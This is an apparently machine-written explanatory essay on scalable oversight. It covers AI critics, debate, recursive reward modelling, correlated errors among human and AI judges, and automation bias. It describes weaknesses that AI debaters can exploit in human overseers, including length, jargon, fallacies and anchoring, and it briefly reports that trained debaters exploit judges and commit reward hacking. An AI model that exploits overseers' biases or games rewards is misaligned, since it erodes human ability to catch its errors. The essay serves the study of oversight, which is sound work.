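# Human overseers who are trained and coached by the AI they oversee

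## What it means for an AI to coach the person who checks it

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write, and engineers use those judgements to train and evaluate the models. These people are overseers, who have to catch, correct or grade an AI system's outputs. Their job gets harder as models take on longer and more specialised work, so developers have begun to give them coaching from AI, meaning suggestions, critiques or feedback they receive while doing the work or learning to do it. This help often comes from the system under review or a closely related model. Coaching is part of scalable oversight (Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight"), a research programme that looks for ways to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well alone.

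For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI had contractors look for mistakes in Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around fifty minutes on each review. For some reviews, the form already contained a critique written by a model named CriticGPT. Contractors could keep, delete or reword its comments, or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but less often reworded them or added new ones, so much of their job had become choosing from the model's list. CriticGPT was also closely related to the model they were checking, because it and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one partly trained model.

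*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that a model's critiques were substantially less helpful than critiques written by people. In the 2024 work, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases for code with naturally occurring errors.

### The circle

Training and coaching can feed each other. In outline:

1. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model on the ratings.
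2. That model, or an assistant built from it, offers critiques or verdicts to the people who rate.
3. People approve or reject outputs with this help in front of them, and developers train the next model on their approvals. The next model then does the coaching.

CriticGPT shows the first two steps in detail. Contractors scored critiques from 1 to 7. OpenAI used those scores, along with ordinary ratings of ChatGPT, to train a reward model, a second program that predicts what score a person would give. It then tuned CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted scores. The third step was the purpose of the work but not part of the experiment. McAleese and colleagues wanted better human verdicts because training on human feedback can be no better than the people giving it.

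Before rating critiques, most contractors planted a subtle bug in the code themselves. This kept the process from being entirely circular, because they knew of one real bug and could score a critique without taking the critic's word for it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the circle can drift without an anchor like that. An alert overseer studies a plan and sometimes withholds approval, while a tired one approves any plan whose rationale reads fluently. If the developer counts both approvals as success, training starts to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer even less alert, without anyone intending it. This is an argument about what could happen, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

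Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured one part of this process in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They asked 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York about health and vaccine decisions, with a list of 20 possible tags. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. When workers tagged without help, their tags overlapped with 40% of the tags GPT-4 proposed. When other workers could see GPT-4's proposals, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then used each set of human tags as the answer key for grading GPT-4. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and wrong ones, was 0.47 against the key from unaided workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its proposals.

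GPT-4's tags were the same both times, and only the answer key changed. The new key may have been better, since the tags required interpretation and the unaided workers agreed with each other only moderately. But nobody could tell that from the higher score, and a developer who had only the second key would have concluded that the model was good at the task.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, already works this way. It shows human reviewers the labels a first AI judge proposes, then uses the reviewers' labels to decide which AI judges to trust. As a safeguard, reviewers must pick a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". This may not help much, because workers who saw text-only suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also had to pick labels themselves, and the overlap still doubled.

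### Ways of being coached

An overseer may learn the task from the AI system they check. Training people is expensive. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project in which annotators correct AI-written descriptions of video, training was the largest single cost and the main reason the first release stopped at about 4,000 videos. The paper suggests using stronger critique models to speed up training. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, likewise proposes, as future work, assistants that teach raters. A person who learns this way gets their idea of what a mistake looks like from the system, and keeps it when the assistant is off. This can help, as when call-centre workers pick up good habits from software that proposes replies, but it is a worry when the training leaves out the system's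 own mistakes.

In another arrangement, the overseer already knows the job and receives suggestions while judging, as OpenAI's contractors did. Researchers can measure the effect of this help by having the same person judge with and without it. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos on their own, then again with an AI judge's scores and reasons on screen. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. In ordinary work, this kind of help also becomes training, because someone who reads a model's critiques every day for a year learns from them.

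The third possibility is to use a different model as the assistant. This helps most when the assistant makes different mistakes from the model being checked, but the two models are often less different than they seem. Jain and colleagues, for example, further trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences from Gemini's answers by searching the web.

### Skill and independence

Skill is how often the overseer is right. Unaided skill is how well the overseer does without the AI. Independence is the extent to which the overseer and the AI make errors on different cases. An overseer can gain one of these while losing another.

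Take invented numbers. A model errs in 5% of cases. If the overseer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all outputs are wrong and get through. If the overseer accepts 80% of the wrong outputs, 4% do. It would be natural to call the second overseer less skilled, but that need not be so. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and compare three overseers who each give 50 mistaken verdicts:

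| Overseer | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Verdicts that are right | Wrong outputs that get through, as a share of all | Correlation with the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10 | 40 | 95% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Trusting | 40 | 10 | 95% | 4% | 0.79 |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 1.00 |

The last column ranges from 0, where the two sets of errors are unrelated, to 1, where they occur on exactly the same cases. All three people are right 95% of the time, including the one who does nothing, so accuracy alone is a poor test of an overseer when the system is usually right.

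Coaching can make an overseer more skilled and less independent at the same time. Suppose an assistant can flag 90 out of 100 errors. An unaided overseer catches 60 of the 100, at the same 60% rate whether or not the assistant can flag them. A coached overseer catches 90% of the errors the assistant can flag, but only 20% of the other 10, because the overseer relaxes when the assistant flags nothing. The coached total is 81 + 2 = 83. Coaching has improved the overall count, but the overseer now misses 8 of the 10 errors the assistant cannot flag, up from 4 without coaching.

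Whether that trade is a good one depends on the mix of errors, and the circle changes the mix. Suppose each round of training removes the errors the overseer caught and leaves the rest alone, while the assistant and the overseers stay as they were:

| Rounds of training | Errors left, unaided overseer | Of these, the assistant cannot flag | Errors left, coached overseer | Of these, the assistant cannot flag |
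|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The coached overseer is well ahead for two rounds, barely ahead after the third, and behind after the fourth, even though no one has become worse at the job. With these catch rates, coaching is an advantage only while the assistant can flag more than about 57% of the remaining errors, and the first round of training already lowers that share to 53%. Real training also creates new errors, and developers would improve the assistant between rounds, which could delay or prevent the coached overseer's falling behind. Even with these complications, an overseer's value depends on which errors remain to be caught.

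One way a coached person can go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, and Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers are expected to watch for it under the European Union's AI Act. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who check a powerful model usually know it is right most of the time, so some deference is reasonable. In the table, the person who accepts everything still gets a respectable score.

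Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by looking at the cases the AI gets wrong. People over-rely on the AI if they do worse on those cases with its help than without it. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore not enough to prove over-reliance, because the person might have got that case wrong anyway. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, where people stay wrong on cases the AI got right and could have helped with.

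*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Showing them the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Since accuracy didn't fall where the AI was wrong, there was no over-reliance in the strict sense. Yet the paper also reports that people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. These findings can both be true if the questions were so hard that many people would have missed them on their own.

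### How many judges is a panel worth?

Developers rarely depend on one overseer. They collect several verdicts and take the average or the majority, in the hope that one person's slip will cancel another's. Slips cancel only if they are different slips. Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges.

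The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of cases to the next. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of a single judge by n. When the judges' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance. Medical researchers make the same correction when they assign whole clinics, rather than single patients, to a treatment. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains that patients of one clinic tend to be alike, so the trial needs more of them.

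Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work and applies it to AI judges. The formula assumes that the judges err about equally often, that their votes have equal weight, and that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number. They mainly treated the errors as jointly normal, a multi-variable version of the bell curve. However many judges are added, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is two when r = 0.5. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this ceiling for experts who are all equally correlated.

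The formula describes the variance of an average error rate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, which has to be checked by looking at the votes. Kohli put 1,000 language questions to nine AI judges from seven model families. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

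Correlated errors do the most damage when advisers are unanimous. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in twenty million questions. If the hidden variables that drive their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (a slightly different quantity from r), all 14 are wrong about once in 66. The person receiving the advice would see a unanimous vote and could not tell from the votes that it was wrong.

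These panels consist of machines, but the same arithmetic applies to people who all read one assistant's critique, because shared advice raises r. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance. Project managers normally read high agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Here, part of the agreement came from all five workers seeing the same GPT-4 tags, so their answers were not five independent judgments.

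The correlations also show how much it helps to use a different model as the assistant. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Even so, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found less benefit among the strongest models, where judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 between three Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight model gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and an overseer needs to be skilled as well as independent.

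### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this debate needs to dispute the arithmetic. They differ over which numbers describe real overseers.

One view is that AI help makes oversight stronger. McAleese and colleagues start from the fact that unaided people already miss many errors and will miss more as models improve. On this view, catching 83 errors in 100 instead of 60 is a worthwhile gain, and the 17 still missed are a reason to build better critics. An opposing view is that the help erodes overseers' skills. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that automation leaves operators least prepared when they have to step in. If they are right, the unaided catch rate will fall below 60%, because overseers who work with an assistant for years will lose the skill to catch the errors it misses.

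Those two camps disagree about whether coached people keep their unaided skill and whether their errors become more like the system's. Each question needs its own evidence, since a person could stay just as skilled and still come to look only where the assistant points.

A third view is that people and AI should judge separately and have their verdicts combined afterwards. The main method is confidence-based routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization. The AI's verdict stands where its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. The camps overlap here, because Jain and colleagues also tested giving those people some help from the AI. Researchers dispute whether a system's confidence is a good guide to where it errs, which matters because people never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

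## The view that AI help lets people oversee stronger systems

People who favour AI-assisted oversight start from the premise that even independent overseers can't reliably judge work they don't understand. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what a person can still do. On easy tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. On harder ones, such as a backflip by a strangely built robot, a person can't demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise success. Ordinary human feedback fails on the hardest tasks, where the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models were already too capable for typical people to evaluate consistently without help.

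On tasks like these, independence is easy to get and worth little. A coin toss errs on different cases from the model, and nobody would hire one as an overseer. A person who does slightly better than a coin isn't much more use. Suppose a person is right on 55% of two-choice questions, a model is right on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, the model is wrong 21% of the time. When they disagree, it is wrong 29% of the time. The person's objection is barely a warning, and anyone who overturned the model's answer at every disagreement would be making things worse in 71% of those cases. (The 55% and 75% come from a real experiment, described below.)

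Supporters of this view argue that human overseers lack the skill they need, and that only help from AI can improve along with the systems being overseen. They know this help may be wrong or dishonest, so they try to design ways for a person to use a system's advice without having to trust it.

### Critique, debate and recursive reward modelling

The proposals share the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this explicitly but notes that a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as the question was to solve. Leike, Krueger and colleagues expect evaluation to become easier again once the system also has to explain its answer.

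Critique is the simplest method. One model answers a question, the same model or another lists flaws in the answer, and a person checks each alleged flaw. Confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it.

Debate adds an opponent, because a critique can itself be wrong. It works as follows:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, for their own answer or against the other's.
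3. A person reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that both debaters thought decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. In the same way, a beginner at the board game Go can't evaluate a champion's move but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

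The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, debaters trying to win should end up telling the truth.

In recursive reward modelling, people first train a model on tasks they can judge alone, using a reward model to represent what they want. The trained model then helps them evaluate the next one, which works on harder tasks, and so on. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes each level as relying on feedback from the level below. The method deliberately adopts the circle of training and coaching described in the previous section. McAleese and colleagues regard critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know when a second would be appropriate.

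### The analogy with interactive proofs

Interactive proofs are a precise model of how a weak judge can learn from a strong source that may be lying. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability (completeness), and a dishonest prover can convince it of a false statement only with low probability (soundness).

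In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the friend has to guess and will be right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The person can therefore learn that the colours differ without being able to see the difference.

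The person is safe because they know for certain whether they swapped the balls, and the friend can't predict the coin. If the friend chose when to swap, or kept the record of the swaps, the test would be worthless. The analogy therefore still requires a little independence. The checks and the random choices must be the verifier's own, but everything else can come from the prover. An overseer who learned from the AI what counts as a mistake, or who looks only at the lines the assistant has highlighted, doesn't meet that condition.

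In a debate, the opponent largely fills the role that the coin fills here. To show how much debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program. If the program can only check proposed solutions, it can handle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

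In their example, Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. For a number with 100 digits, about 330 such steps narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge only adds and subtracts along the way, then tests whether that number is prime.

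Later work made the scheme more practical in theory. In the original version, the honest debater could need an exponential number of steps to defend the truth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that it can be enough for the judge to inspect a small part of the transcript.

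Most of this theory models the judge as a program that gets each small step right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that its result treats the verifier as an algorithm and that an actual human would need a separate formal treatment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) comes closer to real people by allowing human judgement to be sometimes wrong. Its guarantees cover computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. To meet that condition, the paper suggests rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Taking the majority helps only to the extent that people err on different questions, which is less likely if they all use the same assistant.

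The key assumption, then, is that once the dispute has shrunk to something small, the person will judge it correctly, or at least has no weaknesses that the AI can find and steer towards. Occasional random slips do limited harm, but a habit such as favouring the longer answer is much more dangerous, because training rewards whichever debater exploits it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any given setting.

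### What critiques have added

The first experiments used critiques. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries written by models, by people, and by people trying to mislead. They found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques, and they found the planted flaw in the misleading summaries 50% more often.

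Most of the flaws that assisted labellers reported came directly from the model, which supplied about as many as unaided labellers found in total. For every 10 flaws an unaided labeller found, an assisted one reported about 15, of which about 10 came from the model and 5 from the labeller. The labellers would have found some of the model's 10 anyway, so the drop from 10 to 5 doesn't prove that they searched less hard. But the 50% is a net gain, so assisted labellers could still have missed flaws they would have found alone.

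Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. But their ability to write critiques did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. The models could apparently detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and an overseer who relied on the critiques would not learn about those flaws.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to apply the method to the code reviews described in the previous section. Contractors planted bugs and were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though this rule was loosely enforced. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of these bugs than contractors working alone. The researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes, from most to least important: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes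 didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot.

Oversight depends on what the person and the critic achieve together, which McAleese and colleagues tested on bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught in ChatGPT's real output. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors without it, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The teams did report fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. A critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs but also raises more false alarms. The teams struck a better balance between the two than the researchers could get by adjusting the critic.

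So the contractors mainly filtered out the critic's false alarms. The results do not show them finding real bugs that the critic had missed, which is what an independent overseer is for. They may have found some, since a team can match the critic's overall rate while catching partly different bugs, but a comprehensiveness rating doesn't show whether this happened.

OpenAI also ran a critic over mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out. There was no answer key, so a mistaken critique that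 persuaded the contractor would have counted as a success. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing old ones, and that new consistent biases could harm training.

If critiques are easier to judge than answers, critiques of critiques might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators who had bachelor's degrees. At first, people judged other people's work. On school mathematics questions, annotators who answered alone were right 66% of the time. Those who compared two earlier answers reached 83%, and those who also compared two critiques reached 91%. Much of this improvement came from pooling effort, since a majority vote among five people working alone, which takes about as much work as the last stage, reached 82%. The last stage beat this kind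 of vote by 9 points in mathematics and by 2 to 5 points on the other four tests.

The annotators then judged work by two sizes of the AI model Qwen2.5, on mathematics and English tests that were hard for them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test and model | AI's own answers | Person alone | Person with two AI answers | With AI critiques too | With critiques of critiques too |
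|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46 | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63 | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, smaller model | 52 | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, larger model | 66 | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People did better than the AI output they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons, which is an encouraging sign that weaker judges can add something. The largest gains came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of four cases, and adding critiques of critiques helped in only one. Some of these differences amount to one or two questions.

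Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because identical outputs left nothing to compare. This excluded consistent errors, which matter most for oversight. When Wen and colleagues used AI models as judges, the judges rarely corrected these errors. Given two wrong answers, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer 1.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 did so 13.6% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether people would do better.

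### Debate in front of human judges

Debate is supposed to help with that kind of error, because one side always has a reason to attack the model's preferred answer. Recent experiments with people give this idea some support. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with different prior beliefs judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, lowered it by 1.3%.

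In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, taking three short turns each. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

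Grouping the judges' separate verdicts and weighting them by confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This result came from a reanalysis of the researchers' existing data, not a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. That fits how panels work, since separate verdicts contribute more to a panel's accuracy than verdicts people have talked each other into.

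Guessing on a two-choice question is right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is a modest result. Carro and colleagues put the same kind of questions to five weaker commercial models, without any debate, and these were right 85–93% of the time. Someone who believed one of those models would have done far better than the people who judged debates. The experiment shows that debate can correct false beliefs when half of what people hear is false. It did not include a group who saw Claude's preferred answer, so it can't show that debate is better than believing a model that is usually right.

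Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the assumption about judges directly. They prompted AI debaters to argue over who was guilty in detective stories, using only facts from the story. In some debates one side also used a manipulative style: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an argument built to fix the reader's first impression. The 369 participants each judged one debate without having read the story. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

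The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of a random rhetorical trick. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker AI model as the judge, reports that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Word limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With that restriction, debate training did reduce reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task properly. The paper cautions that people overseeing superhuman AI would be in a different position.

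Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap is between two stories and two others, and may partly reflect which mysteries were harder. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that was using the manipulation. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time.

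### When the judge has already seen the answer

Real overseers usually know what the model has said, and they know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues built two studies around that situation. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. People gave a first answer alone, chatted with the model and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a one-round debate. (The participants talked to GPT-3.5, although the introduction to the study gives the 75% figure for GPT-4.)

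People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and in 72 of these the person still ended up with the right one. In 20 of the 72, the model had changed its answer during the chat, and in 40 the person had caught it in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. On average, though, people over-relied on the model. When its answer was wrong, the odds they gave to that answer roughly doubled by the end of the conversation.

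Reading both arguments made people more cautious. Their odds on the model's answer rose about threefold during the study, compared with fivefold for people who had not seen the arguments. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group with the arguments was clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

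The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up to help them check its answer. This very direct form of coaching didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. In the first wave of participants, the people with the list did slightly worse. In the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer to most of the questions, there was no difference.

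People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after searching, even in the wrong ones, although the research should have exposed some of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion.

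Ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled both weak and strong participants towards its own score of 75%. This is only a hint, because there were just ten people and they were not assigned at random, but it is the pattern one would expect if coaching replaced people's own judgement instead of adding to it.

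These results look very different from the best-known early success, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). In that study, people chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, a timed reading test. On both, people with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people alone, which is the result supporters of scalable oversight hope to see.

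Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and suggest that part of the result may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right on 65% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. By deferring on the questions they don't know, the person scores 30 + 0.65 × 70, or about 76%, which is about 11 points higher than the model, without having to evaluate any arguments.

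On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. The gap was wider in a second set of data, at 3.6 against 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gain, one might expect the conversations that led to correct answers to be longer. But people probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern is consistent with the gain having another source but doesn't prove it. Conversation length made no difference on QuALITY, where the gain may have a different cause than on MMLU.

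If the explanation is right, the success depended on people knowing things the model did not. The gain came from their unaided skill and independence, and it will shrink as models learn more.

### The reply open to defenders

Defenders of scalable oversight can object that Recchia and colleagues tested weak versions of their methods. The debate had only one round of arguments, and most participants were not specialists. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to help. A model trained to write critiques, as CriticGPT was, might have done better.

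They can also question the comparison with simply accepting the model's answer. Accepting everything scores 75% only because GPT-4 was giving its best answer. These methods are meant for models that are trying to mislead, and deferring to such a model would offer no protection. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where a lone adviser could be arguing for a falsehood, listening to the adviser gave no benefit, but debate did. Overall accuracy may also be the wrong target. An overseer contributes by catching errors, and people who read both arguments did better on the model's errors.

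That answer makes more depend on the quality of the judge, and here supporters have ideas but less evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges, which would make people consider the evidence and the logic separately. In their study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though careful readers may have been more likely to mention it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also gives supporters some reason for hope. It used AI models in both roles and found that more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judges. Recchia and colleagues reply that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may already have known the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that debate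 did best of the four methods tested in the 2025 work at a fixed gap in ability, but success fell for all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

The decisive experiment would show people the answer of a strong, usually correct model, then test whether debate or critique makes them more accurate than that answer alone does. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which a method had passed this test with human judges and a modern frontier model.

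## The view that relying on AI wears down the people who check it

An experiment like that would measure how AI help affects people's judgement over a few hours or weeks, but critics of AI-assisted oversight worry about its effects over years. They can accept that an assistant helps someone who already knows the job, and still doubt that this person will know it as well after years of approving an AI's work.

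### The irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated what they could and left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Both jobs require knowledge that operators used to pick up by running the plant themselves.

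An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may control the process no better than a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than usual.

Operators also have to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone answering an alarm may have to act before they understand its current state.

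Watching is no easier, since studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge considered it a more serious problem that engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Supporters of scalable oversight hope to make much the same task possible with help from AI. Bainbridge had doubts about computer advice too, because operators who follow it react more slowly and get no practice working the problem out.

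Better automation may therefore call for more training. Operators whose system fails once in ten years need drills, because they don't get the practice that weekly failures would give them.

How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the old skill an overseer still needs. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, asks whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. Many forms of oversight require less. A plant operator has to take the controls, but someone reading a model's critique of a program only has to tell whether the alleged bug is real. The old skill matters most for errors that no assistant flags, because the overseer has to find those alone.

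### From less practice to faster approval

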